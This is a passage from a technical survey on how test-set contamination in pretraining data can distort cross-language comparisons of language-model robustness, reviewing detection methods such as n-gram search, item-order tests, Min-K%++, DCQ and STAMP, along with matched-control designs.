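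The lower-resource language, L, can therefore falsely appear more robust either because recall breaks easily in English or because it holds up in L. Either can happen with little exposure. If recall survives as in the example, memorising 5% of the items in L lowers its measured rate by about 2 points, and memorising 20% lowers it by about 8. An 8-point drop is as large as any advantage for low-resource languages that Lent found on Bible text.

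### Does recall survive an edit?

The Bloomz experiments are the best evidence that a model can recall a memorised test item even when the source sentence is reworded. The researchers changed the source sentences and checked whether Bloomz still produced the memorised Tamil translation. Another LLM either paraphrased the source or produced a new one by translating the Portuguese version of the item. For Vietnamese sources, the paraphrases overlapped with the original wording by 62.6 BLEU, and Bloomz scored 62.2. The sentences made from Portuguese overlapped by only 30.8, yet Bloomz scored higher on them, at 79.4, so recall did not depend on exact wording.

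Names often survived these rewrites, so the researchers tested whether names triggered recall. Replacing one name in each sentence lowered Bloomz's scores by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered the scores by 10 to 20. But Llama, which had no reported exposure to FLORES, also lost about 5 and 10 points, respectively. Even a correct translation of the new names loses points because the reference still contains the old ones. At most about half of Bloomz's loss can therefore be attributed to failed recall.

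A few typing errors change a sentence much less than a paraphrase does, so this evidence suggests that memorised items would withstand them. An attack such as TextFooler is a harder test because it targets the words on which the answer depends. Bloomz was also fine-tuned on FLORES, which probably had a stronger effect than incidental exposure through web text would have.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy's results on finding names suggest the opposite, that models recall words from the fine-tuning data and that this recall is fragile. The answer in that task is a set of words in the text, so replacing those words removes exactly what the model had learned, whereas topic labels depend less on any single word.

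Pretraining on a text without its label could still, in principle, affect an attack. An encoder that has memorized a verse can fill in a missing word, so it might recover a misspelled word, and its output might barely change when TextFooler deletes one. In the closest check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared English items with and without exposed source sentences and found no consistent difference. This agrees with the small effect of one-sided exposure in translation.

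The two causes of a false advantage thus apply to different kinds of test. For a widely copied benchmark such as XNLI, the English version probably appears most often in the pretraining data, so L would look more robust only if recall is fragile. Gemini 1.5 Flash's larger loss in English than in Thai on XNLI would fit this explanation, but a harsh enough attack would produce the same result without any exposure. For Bible text in a very small language, L would look more robust if recall is sturdy. This explanation is harder to support because the verses usually appear in pretraining data without labels, and the model may be too weak in the language to benefit from them.

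A direct test would run the attack separately on exposed and unexposed items in the lower-resource language and compare the success rates. None of the studies described here did this for classification. Without such a test, the possible error is large. With the accuracies in the example and 30% of the items memorised, a measured attack success rate of 0.40 could mean a rate on unseen items as low as 0.31, if the edits stop the model from recalling memorised answers, or as high as 0.59, if the attack overturns only 10% of those answers.

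## Checking whether a model has seen the test data

When developers publish a model's training text, the best check is to search it for the test items. A match is direct evidence, because anyone can open the document and see whether it contains the item with its label, the item alone, or only its source passage. Most developers keep the text secret, so researchers must infer exposure from the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests tend to be least reliable in the languages with the least text.

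### Searching the training text

Most searches look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both a test item and a training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a typical search. The developers prepared items from 208 benchmarks and searched every training document for 8-grams that matched any of them. But they removed the matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so the training data may still contain items from the other 190.

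The highest match rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. In a dataset of 10 million documents, that would be 2,600 documents, enough to contain all 1,004 items of SIB-200. The share of test items that appear in the corpus is therefore more useful for judging a test score than the share of documents that match.

The K2-Horizon developers adapted decon, a tool the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3*, the models' developers concentrated on the later stages of pretraining because earlier work suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. Anyone relying on a developer's filter should therefore check which tests and training stages it covered.

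Researchers can also run their own searches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text, including two public pretraining corpora (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and recent snapshots of Common Crawl, the web archive from which many developers draw their data. Their index takes up less than half the space of the text and usually counts the occurrences of a phrase within seconds. To check a test item, they cut it into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at each word, and calculated

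η = (number of strings that occur in the corpus) / (number of strings in the item).

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. These are the percentages of dirty items for four English tests:

| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl 2025-05 | Common Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
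| MMLU (knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |

The SQuAD figure is twelve times as high in one of the two Common Crawl snapshots as in the other, although both date from early 2025. A rate from one corpus is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even when both come from the same archive.

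The type of match also matters. For SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched for the reading passages, which come from Wikipedia, so a match may just be the source article. Across all the tests, an LLM judge classified 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline as appearing with their correct answer in the test's own format, and 10.9% as appearing without the answer. Robustness studies should report matches with and without the label separately.

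Their search requires identical characters, including capitals. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible index for Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. The index ignores capitals and accents and can allow extra words inside a phrase, so a search for "climate change" can also find "climate action and change". Building it took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model.

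This index covers 8.6 trillion of Apertus's 15.2 trillion training tokens, and two of its features matter for comparisons between languages. For languages outside the 20 with the most text, it holds a random third of the FineWeb2 web corpus, so a search in those languages could easily miss a test item. In the best-quality European text, about 68% of documents were repeats, and the index keeps only one copy of each. A search can therefore return far fewer hits than the number of times the model was trained on the text.

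A fixed match length also covers different amounts of text in different languages. At the average word lengths in the Indian sentiment texts that Ghosh and colleagues attacked, 50 characters cover about ten Hindi words but only five Malayalam ones. Eight words cover about 42 characters in Hindi and 78 in Malayalam, which reverses the imbalance. In Thai, words can't be counted until a program has found the word boundaries. A fairer approach is to search for some newly written sentences in each language and set that language's match length so that few of them produce a hit.

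### What paraphrase and translation hide

The K2-Horizon developers state that their scan will not find paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such filters miss. They collected pairs of a test problem and a training document that set the same programming task in different words, then applied filters published by several developers. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the pairs for one programming test and 0.3% for another. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. A reworded news sentence may keep more of its original wording than a reworded programming task, so the filters might do better on text classification.

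To find these pairs, the researchers used an encoder that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They took the training texts closest to each test item and had an LLM judge whether they were real duplicates. The judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample, but it missed up to 30% of one kind of real duplicate. Processing 260 gigabytes, which covered only 1% of the pretraining data plus the later training sets, took two days on eight high-end graphics processors.

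A multilingual encoder could extend this method to translations, once someone has checked its similarity scores in each language.

Translated test items are easier to find in training data when they contain formulas, which stay the same across languages. *Apertus* (2025) gives the example of a maths problem in the English training data that overlapped by 62% with an Urdu test item, because only the instructions were in another language. A news sentence has no formulas, and its Kyrgyz translation shares almost no characters with the English, so a researcher should search for the test in every language in which it exists. Even then, the search may miss another translator's version of the same item.

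Someone who reads the language needs to check the matches. The filter in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) flagged 9,114 samples in PangeaInstruct, a multilingual training set. The developers inspected 100 of them and estimated that about 71% of the flagged samples were real translations of benchmark items. Because they inspected only 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 80%, or roughly 5,700 to 7,300 samples.

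When a corpus is machine-translated from English, a match with test data in an English document can also identify its translated copies. Before translating their English documents, Idahl and colleagues searched them for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from the tests.

### The order of the items

When the training text is secret, researchers can test the model for signs of memorization. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the items in a test file. For most tests the order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If it assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it has probably seen the file.

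The researchers divide the file into consecutive blocks and calculate for each block i

sᵢ = log p(block i in its published order) − average log p(block i after shuffling),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole block. A t-test then shows whether the average of sᵢ is reliably above zero. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also detects only the test file itself, read in order. A model could know every Bible verse in Taxi1500 from Bible websites and still pass.

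Oren and colleagues tested the method on a model they trained from scratch, with ten test sets planted in its training data. They could not detect sets that appeared once, but they detected some that appeared twice and most that appeared about four times or more. For sets that appeared ten times, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. All the planted sets were in English, and most had about 1,000 items.

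As a control, they also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, so its training data could not have included the benchmarks. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and for 14 of them the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, a model older than MMLU. The examples in those files were evidently not in arbitrary order, so the researchers left the files out.

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the method to seven models and seven multilingual datasets and flagged 45 of the 49 combinations. XNLI and FLORES, the translation test from which SIB-200 was built, were flagged for all seven models. The four combinations not flagged were two Llama 3.1 models on a summarisation test and Aya-23 on two other datasets.

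These results are less informative about individual languages than they look. The researchers drew 5,000 items per dataset, spread evenly over its languages, and reached one verdict for all the languages together. English and a few other large languages could have produced the positive result for FLORES, so that result doesn't establish whether a model has seen the Kyrgyz data.

Some of the datasets probably also break the assumption that order is arbitrary. XQuAD has several questions about each passage, so the same passage can appear several times in a row, and repeated text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen the test. The mixture of languages may cause a similar problem. FLORES covers about 200 languages, which leaves 25 items for each, while a block held about 104 items. If the sample listed one language after another, shuffling a block would mix four or more languages,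 and any model would assign the shuffled text a lower probability. Ahuja and colleagues report no control like BioMedLM that would have revealed such effects.

The order of the file is a less convincing explanation for the positive XNLI results, because it should have made older models test positive too. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on a smaller scale, and Ahuja and colleagues list its XNLI results as negative for all three older models they compare. This gives some reason to suspect that newer models have seen XNLI, but does not show in which languages.

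### Token probabilities and masked options

Min-K%++ looks for unusual confidence in single items. For each token xₜ in a text, it calculates

zₜ = (log p(xₜ) − μₜ) / σₜ,

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the token given the preceding text. The mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ describe the log probabilities of all the tokens that the model might have produced at that point, weighted by how likely each one is. The score for the text is the average of its lowest values, for example the lowest 20%. The idea is that even the most surprising words in a text are less surprising to a model that has read it before.

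A score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the scores of similar texts that the model has not seen. They then report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the unseen texts are newer or about different topics, the AUROC may reflect those differences instead of exposure. Suitable unseen texts may be hard to find in a language with only one public test.

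The method also needs strong memorisation. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) planted four English tests once each in the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. Min-K%++ and four related measures all had an AUROC of about 0.5.

Masked-option guessing applies to multiple-choice tests. The researcher shuffles the answer options, hides the text of one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces the hidden text word for word has probably seen the item. Another sign is that the model chooses an option's original letter more than about 25% of the time, the rate expected without exposure when there are four options. Sentiment and topic classification use the same few labels for every text, so filling in a hidden label would not indicate exposure. A researcher could hide a word in the text instead, but the model can often infer that word from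 context.

### Decoys and paraphrases

The Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ) checks for exposure using only a model's answers. Another LLM writes four versions of a test item by replacing some words with synonyms, and the model is asked to pick the original. Models often prefer certain answer positions, so the quiz has two rounds. The first offers only the four rewritten versions and a "none of these" option, which shows which positions the model tends to avoid. The second puts the original in one of those positions. If the model then chooses the original, position preference is unlikely to be the reason.

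With five options, random guessing gives 20%. But a model that answers mostly by position should score lower, because the quiz puts the original in a position the model rarely chooses. In an audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, Phi-4 picked the original only 2.3% of the time on one dataset. For such a model, a fairer baseline is how often it chose the position that now holds the original in the first round. A score near 20% could then indicate recognition.

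STAMP, the method that Rastogi and colleagues propose, requires the owner of a test to act before publishing it. An LLM rephrases each item several times. Each version carries its own watermark, a slight preference for certain words that a secret key selects. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, the owner calculates for each item

dᵢ = PPL(public version) − average PPL(private versions),

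where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. A model that has never seen the test has no reason to prefer the public version, so the average of dᵢ should be close to zero. A clearly negative average is evidence of exposure.

STAMP detected all four planted tests, with p-values below 0.001, although each test appeared only once. On a model without the planted tests, the p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.54. The method worked consistently with 600 items per test. It needs token probabilities. All these tests were in English.

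### The October 2026 audit

Uppadhyay and colleagues applied both methods to seven recent open models. They ran STAMP on nine multilingual datasets and counted a model-language pair as contaminated if p was below 0.05. At that threshold, about 5% of pairs should test positive even if no model has seen any of the data. The table compares this expected number of positives with the number observed. The last column gives the average DCQ recognition rate.

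| Dataset | Pairs tested | Flagged by STAMP | Expected by chance | DCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 28 | 19 (67.9%) | 1 | 32.6% |
| MGSM (maths) | 77 | 35 (45.5%) | 4 | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (maths, mostly African languages) | 124 | 26 (21.0%) | 6 | 18.4% |
| IndicParam (knowledge) | 69 | 3 (4.3%) | 3 | 14.7% |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 98 | 2 (2.0%) | 5 | 19.6% |
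| Global MMLU (knowledge) | 292 | 5 (1.7%) | 15 | 17.5% |
| FLORES (translation) | 1,252 | 15 (1.2%) | 63 | not tested |
| INCLUDE (knowledge) | 308 | 3 (1.0%) | 15 | 18.8% |
| MILU (knowledge) | 77 | 0 (0.0%) | 4 | 21.7% |

The results for PAWS-X and MGSM are far above chance, and DCQ also gave its highest rates for these two. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older, better-known datasets are more contaminated than recent ones.

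The low rates are harder to interpret. FLORES produced 15 positive results, when chance alone should have produced about 63, and Global MMLU and INCLUDE also produced fewer than expected by chance. A valid test should not fall this far below its false-alarm rate, so something probably biased the results against detection.

The most likely cause is the way the audit used STAMP. All nine datasets were already public, and Rastogi and colleagues state that STAMP cannot test text published without a watermark. Uppadhyay and colleagues instead compared each original item with nine paraphrases by the LLM Qwen-3.5. Rastogi and colleagues warn against comparing human-written text with LLM paraphrases, because LLMs tend to prefer LLM-written text. That preference would make the paraphrases look more familiar than they should and could hide real exposure to the originals.

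This matters for FLORES, and so for SIB-200. The item-order test flagged FLORES in all seven models, while the audit flagged 1.2% of pairs. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier methods that measured surface overlap, but the item-order test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the items in their published order. A simpler explanation is that Ahuja and colleagues' item-order test gave one result per model for all languages, whereas the audit gave one per language. Both results could be right if the models had seen FLORES in only a few languages. Both could also be wrong, the item-order result because of the file's order and the audit result because of the paraphrases.

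### When a weak test looks like low exposure

The audit's main warning is that both methods rely on another LLM to write the comparison texts, and that LLM is worse in some languages than in others. If it changes very little in a Kyrgyz sentence, the paraphrase has nearly the same perplexity as the original, and exposure leaves no visible gap. If it writes clumsy Kyrgyz, the original may have lower perplexity than the paraphrase even for a model that has never seen the original, which could be mistaken for exposure.

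DCQ has the same problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the decoys, which differed from the originals by 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU but by only 5.8% in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM. In eight of the 85 dataset-language combinations, the difference was below 10%. The quiz was almost unsolvable in those cases, so a low score can't be used to judge exposure. Decoys with spelling mistakes make the quiz easier, since a model can reject them without having seen the original.

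Recognition rates, averaged over the seven models, were higher in English on all five datasets that allow the comparison:

| Dataset | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| AfriMGSM | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| MGSM | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| MILU | 37.9% | 18.6% |
| Global MMLU | 26.1% | 16.6% |

This pattern could arise because models had seen more of the English tests or because GPT-4.1 wrote better decoys in English, and the audit cannot separate the two explanations. Robustness studies face the same problem. An author who finds a smaller accuracy loss in Amharic than in English might run DCQ, get a score near chance in Amharic and rule out recall as the reason. That conclusion would have no basis when the decoys differ by only 5.8%.

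DCQ's prompt also names the dataset, which may help a model recognise it. AfriMGSM and MGSM contain the same English problems from the GSM8K test, so the researchers tested the same 100 items under both names. Recognition differed between the two names by 1 percentage point for Aya-Expanse-8B, 23 points for Gemma-3-12B, and an average of 9.7 points across the seven models. Differences of that size between two models, or between two languages, are therefore weak evidence of different exposure.

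### Exposure in Arabic, testing in English

Behavioural tests can miss translations too. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad fine-tuned four models on English training questions and added 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test items in Arabic. They then gave the models the English test. Min-K%++ was run only on the exposed models:

| Model | Accuracy, 0% | Accuracy, 100% | Min-K%++ AUROC, 100% | Consistency, 0% | Consistency, 50% | Consistency, 100% |
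|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 0.690 | 0.396 | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.332 | 0.431 | 0.338 | 0.176 | 0.526 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.553 | 0.581 | 0.336 | 0.090 | 0.799 | 0.490 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.385 | 0.274 | 0.723 | 0.851 |

All four models gained accuracy in English, and Mistral gained 11 points. Some of this could come from extra training, because the models given more Arabic items also trained for longer. Gemma's scores are close to the 0.25 that guessing would give. The effect also depended on the task, as Mistral's score on XQuAD fell from 0.302 without the Arabic items to 0.114 with all of them.

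Min-K%++ did not detect the exposure. On MMLU its AUROC stayed between 0.33 and 0.44, consistently below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that the seen and unseen texts differed in some other way. Telling whether exposure changed the score at all would require a run on the unexposed models.

Masked-option guessing was no more consistent. LLaMA chose the old letter 26% of the time with 10% of the Arabic items, 64% with half and 46% with all of them. Qwen stayed near or below 25%, and Mistral almost never chose the old letter, although its accuracy had risen the most.

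The researchers also propose measuring cross-lingual consistency. They ask the model each question in English, Arabic and French, with the options shuffled, and count how often it gives the same answer in all three languages. With four options and independent guesses, this would happen 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. Consistency rose with exposure in all four models, though in three it was higher at 50% exposure than at 100%.

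High consistency does not prove that a model has seen the test, and the researchers do not present it as proof. A model that always answers "A" has a consistency of 100%. Gemma may have done something similar, since it gave the same answer in all three languages for 85% of the questions but was right on only 28% of the English ones. Skill also raises consistency, because a model that is 90% accurate in each language must give the same correct answer in all three for at least 70% of the questions. Low consistency does not show that a model hasn't seen the test, either. Mistral gained the most accuracy and ended with the lowest consistency. Even a model that has seen the test will often give different answers in English and in a language it understands poorly.

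### Validating a test in each language

None of these methods has a known detection rate for a lower-resource language. A researcher can measure one by planting texts in a model's training data, as Oren and colleagues did in English. This requires an open model with some ability in the languages under study.

1. **Plant known items.** Collect about 1,200 new texts per language and split them randomly into two halves. Continue the model's pretraining on ordinary text with one half mixed in, and keep the other half out. Use 1, 4 and 10 copies in separate runs, and add a run in which the model sees only a translation. New random splits of the same texts give further runs without more writing. With 20 runs, a detection rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

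2. **Match the false alarms.** Run each test on both halves. Choose its threshold separately in each language, so that it wrongly flags the same small share of the unseen halves everywhere, for example 5%. The detection rate is the share of planted halves that it flags at that threshold.

3. **Correct the comparison.** If a test flags some share of the models in a language, an estimate of the share that has really seen the data is

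   share exposed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a test detects 90% of planted sets in English and 30% in language L, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both. It flags 19 of 40 models in English and 7 of 40 in L. Correcting for the detection and false-alarm rates gives an estimated 50% of models contaminated in both English, (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85, and L, (0.175 − 0.05) / 0.25, even though the test flags almost three times as many models in English.

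4. **Combine different methods.** If two tests each detect 30% of planted sets and make independent errors, accepting a positive result from either one detects 51%, and false alarms rise from 5% to almost 10%. Requiring both to be positive detects only 9%. The researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results. DCQ and paraphrase comparisons are a poor pair, because a bad paraphrasing model can mislead both in the same way.

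The methods have different requirements, which helps in choosing a combination:

| Method | Needs token probabilities? | Exposure it can detect | Main problem in a lower-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item order | yes | the test file, read in order | test files may be too small |
| Min-K%++ | yes | the exact wording | few comparable unseen texts |
| Masked options | no | multiple-choice items | the model may write the language badly |
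| DCQ | no | the exact wording | decoys too similar or faulty |
| STAMP, as designed | yes | a watermarked version | weak paraphrases and watermarks |
| Cross-lingual consistency | no | the content, in any language | poor understanding lowers agreement |

The measured detection rates apply most directly to the model in which researchers planted the texts. A larger model may memorise more, which would make exposure easier to detect. Planting at the end of training also makes detection easier, since Kocyigit and colleagues found that the effect of early exposure fades. Researchers cannot plant texts in a closed model, so they have to use rates measured on open ones and say so.

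A negative result needs its detection rate next to it. Take the same invented test and suppose that, before running it, exposure and no exposure seemed equally likely. A negative result in English lowers the probability of exposure from 50% to about 10%. In language L it lowers it only to 42%, which is hardly worth reporting as evidence. The wording of a report should reflect this:

| Wording | When to use it |
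|---|---|
| Exposed | someone has read the matching document in the training text |
| Exposure detected | a validated test was positive; give its detection and false-alarm rates |
| Not detected | a validated test was negative; give its detection rate in that language |
| Not tested | nobody has measured the test's detection rate in that language |
| Not exposed | the text did not exist, in any language, when the training data were collected |

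By these rules, the right entry for Llama-3.1-8B and the Kyrgyz part of FLORES is "not tested". Ahuja and colleagues obtained a positive result for the model, but only for all the languages together. The audit tested FLORES one language at a time, using paraphrases whose quality in Kyrgyz nobody has measured.

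## Matched controls that separate exposure from resilience

Researchers need a matched control to tell whether seeing a test changed a model's robustness, because evidence of exposure alone does not show its effect. A matched control is a comparison in which exposure differs while the task, its difficulty and the attack stay as equal as possible. Five designs can provide one, and they differ in the resources they require and in how their results can be misleading.

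### Exposed and unexposed items in one language

The simplest design keeps the model, the language and the attack fixed. A researcher searches the training text for each test item, then pairs every exposed item with an unexposed one of similar length, topic and difficulty. A lower attack success rate on the exposed items would suggest that recall protects the model, while a higher rate would suggest that recall is fragile.

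Difficulty is the hardest of these to match, because websites do not copy test items at random. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated what happens when the harder items are the ones that leak. In an invented example, a model has seen 150 of the 500 items on a test. Without exposure, it would get 40% of those 150 right and 80% of the other 350, or 68% overall. With exposure, it gets all 150 right, so its measured accuracy is 86%. Dropping the exposed items gives 80%, which is still 12 points too high because the remaining items are easier.

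One of their corrections keeps the observed answer when an item is probably clean and substitutes a prediction when it is probably exposed:

estimated accuracy = average of [pᵢ·qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·yᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model has seen item i, qᵢ is the predicted probability that it would have answered correctly without exposure, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, if we know exactly which items leaked and correctly predict 40% for them, the corrected accuracy is 68%. The same formula could correct accuracy under attack if qᵢ referred to the edited text, although Wei and colleagues did not try this.

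An imbalance in difficulty also distorts attack success rates. Correct answers to hard items tend to have narrow margins, so exposed items that are harder than average will look fragile even if recall has no effect. Matching on the tested model's confidence makes this worse, because exposure raises that confidence, so hard exposed items are matched with easy unexposed ones. The difficulty estimate should come from a model that was not trained on the items, or from how often human annotators disagree about them.

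The design also needs many items. To detect a difference between attack success rates of 30% and 40% with 80% probability, a study needs about 350 correctly answered items in each group. SIB-200 has 303 items per language in its development and test sets combined.

If the training text is secret, the researcher has to sort items into exposed and unexposed groups by a behavioural score, which works badly at low exposure. In tests by Wei and colleagues with planted English MMLU questions, Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.56 for questions planted once, 0.79 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or more. If 30% of the items in each group belong in the other, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 4 points, so finding no difference is weak evidence against an effect of exposure.

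### A reference model with known training data

A reference model is one whose training data is known to exclude the test material. Researchers test it on the same items as the model under study, in the same language and under the same kind of attack. If the studied model is more robust on the public test, that alone does not show exposure, since it may simply be a better model. Exposure becomes the likelier explanation if this advantage disappears on new items.

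The ideal reference model differs from the studied model only in exposure. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs of English models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They took a web corpus, removed 7,540 documents that matched their test material, and trained a standard model on the rest. They trained the other model in the pair the same way, but inserted passages, biographies and test items into the text.

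No study discussed here has built such pairs in a lower-resource language, so a researcher has to use a less closely matched reference model. XLM-R is one option for SIB-200 because it is older than the translated sentences, though it may have been trained on their English source articles. The monolingual Goldfish models are another option if a search of their training text finds no matches. But a reference model that is older, smaller or trained on fewer languages may respond differently to an attack because of those differences. A sensible minimum requirement is that the two models have similar clean accuracy on new items.

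Even an ideal reference model reveals little about individual items. When the spiking study used the standard Hubble model to identify which items its partner model was trained on, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.56 for items planted once. Reference models are therefore better for comparing averages over a whole test.

### Model size and instruction tuning

The available reference model is often a small encoder, while the model under study is a much larger LLM that has also been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). Either difference could affect robustness even if the LLM never saw the test data.

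*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first released in 2024, is the main study of model size. The study turned ten Pythia models, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, into classifiers by adding a classification layer and fine-tuning each on 20,000 examples per task. One of its attacks, GCG, appends ten tokens to the text, chosen using the model's gradients. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a word-length comparison task. Results for the newer Qwen2.5 models were similarly mixed.

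The exception was a task in which instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests. Every increase in size improved robustness on this task. The researchers attribute this to safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more per example. An LLM's advantage over an encoder could therefore come from such training rather than from size or exposure to the test.

The best recent evidence on model size concerns transfer between languages rather than attacks. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions in the language of the source article and in translation. GPT-OSS 120B answered 25.4% of the translated questions correctly, and the 20-billion version answered 18.0%. But the larger model also answered more questions correctly in the original languages. On questions that the two models answered equally well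 in the original language, they did about equally well in translation. Based on comparisons across model families, Bajpai and colleagues suggest that the pretraining recipe matters more than size.

A comparison between an LLM and an encoder should include several sizes of the LLM, one of them close to the encoder's size, with and without instruction tuning. Qwen2.5 has a version with 0.5 billion parameters and XLM-R large has 0.56 billion, so a researcher could add a classification layer to both and fine-tune them on the same examples. Any remaining difference would have to come from the architecture, the pretraining text or the pretraining method.

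### Planting the test on purpose

Deliberate exposure gives the most direct evidence, because the researcher decides what the model sees. The published injection studies measured accuracy or translation quality. A robustness study would add an attack at the end:

1. Take an open multilingual model that can already do the task in L, and make three copies.
2. Continue pretraining each copy on the same ordinary text. Add none of the test items to one copy, a random half to another and all of them to the third. Replace the missing items with similar text in L, so that all three copies get equal practice in the language.
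3. Repeat the experiment with unlabelled items, labelled items and English translations.
4. Attack every copy on every item.

Exposure is a plausible cause of the robustness result if the attack success rate changes on planted items and changes further when those items appear more often in the training text. The half-exposed copy of the model helps to separate recall from general learning. If its unplanted items become more robust than the same items in the unexposed copy, the model has learned something about the task from the planted items. A comparison within the half-exposed copy alone would miss that gain, because both groups of items share it.

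The Hubble models achieve much of this in a single training run. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so exposed and unexposed items should be equally difficult on average. Together, the insertions made up 0.016% of the larger, 500-billion-token training corpus.

The main risk is an unrealistic dose of exposure. In the Hubble experiments, models memorized text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. The corpus was English, so the experiments do not show whether memorization depends on the size of the whole corpus or only on the amount of text in the item's language. If it depends only on the amount in that language, one copy of a Kyrgyz item would have a much larger effect than one copy of an English item.

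Fine-tuning on test items takes less compute but concentrates the exposure more. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and describes this as a proxy for contamination during pretraining. A positive result shows that exposure can change robustness, but not that it did so in a published comparison. A negative result can be more useful, because if seeing 64 copies of every item late in training leaves the attack success rate unchanged, a few stray copies on the web are unlikely to explain a large advantage.

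The spiking study proposes that developers of closed models plant test items in the training data and record which ones they used. Ten known items were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors, and calibration on Wikipedia passages often carried over to other tests. The experiments covered only English.

### Native and translated text

Parallel items have the same content and label in two languages, so the topic stays fixed while the language varies. But in most parallel tests, the English text is the original and the rest is translated. Translators tend to use simpler and more uniform wording than people who write directly in the language, and they often keep English sentence patterns. If this translated style, which linguists call translationese, is easier for a model than native text, the model may look more robust in L only because the L items are translations.

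A control for this starts with texts from both languages and translates each set into the other. The figures in this invented example are attack success rates:

| Where the texts come from | Tested in English | Tested in L |
|---|---|---|
| written in English | 0.40 (original) | 0.30 (translation) |
| written in L | 0.30 (translation) | 0.40 (original) |

A standard benchmark contains only the first row, so it would show a 10-point advantage for L. Both languages average 0.35 across the two rows.

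Exposure could also cause this pattern. The originals are more likely to have been online than translations made for the study, so fragile recall could make the originals easier to attack. Running the experiment on newly written texts and their translations separates exposure from translationese. Exposure better explains the earlier pattern if the difference disappears, and translationese does if it remains.

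Comparing a translated benchmark with an existing native one is a weaker control, because the questions differ. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, compared MMLU questions translated into Chinese with questions from Chinese exams. Two of three models developed mainly for Chinese scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated questions, while the difference was less than 3 points for three OpenAI models. Translation could explain the lower scores, but so could the subjects and style of the exams. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) makes the same criticism of cross-language comparisons that rely on native tests.

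Lin and colleagues also had an LLM rewrite the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on the questions with the most traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those with the fewest. These figures exclude one model that often failed to give a readable answer. So translationese can make a test harder or easier, and a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

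However, LLMs are a questionable source of natural text. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds signs of translationese in LLM-written text in every language tested, with more in other languages than in English. Native speakers should therefore write, or at least revise, the native versions.

Mistranslation is a separate problem. In the Chinese test, 2 of the 228 sampled items were entirely different questions from their English counterparts. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that translation errors were associated with accuracy losses of whole percentage points, even after controlling for whether the model could answer the English version. Such errors lower clean accuracy in L and leave less accuracy for an attack to remove.

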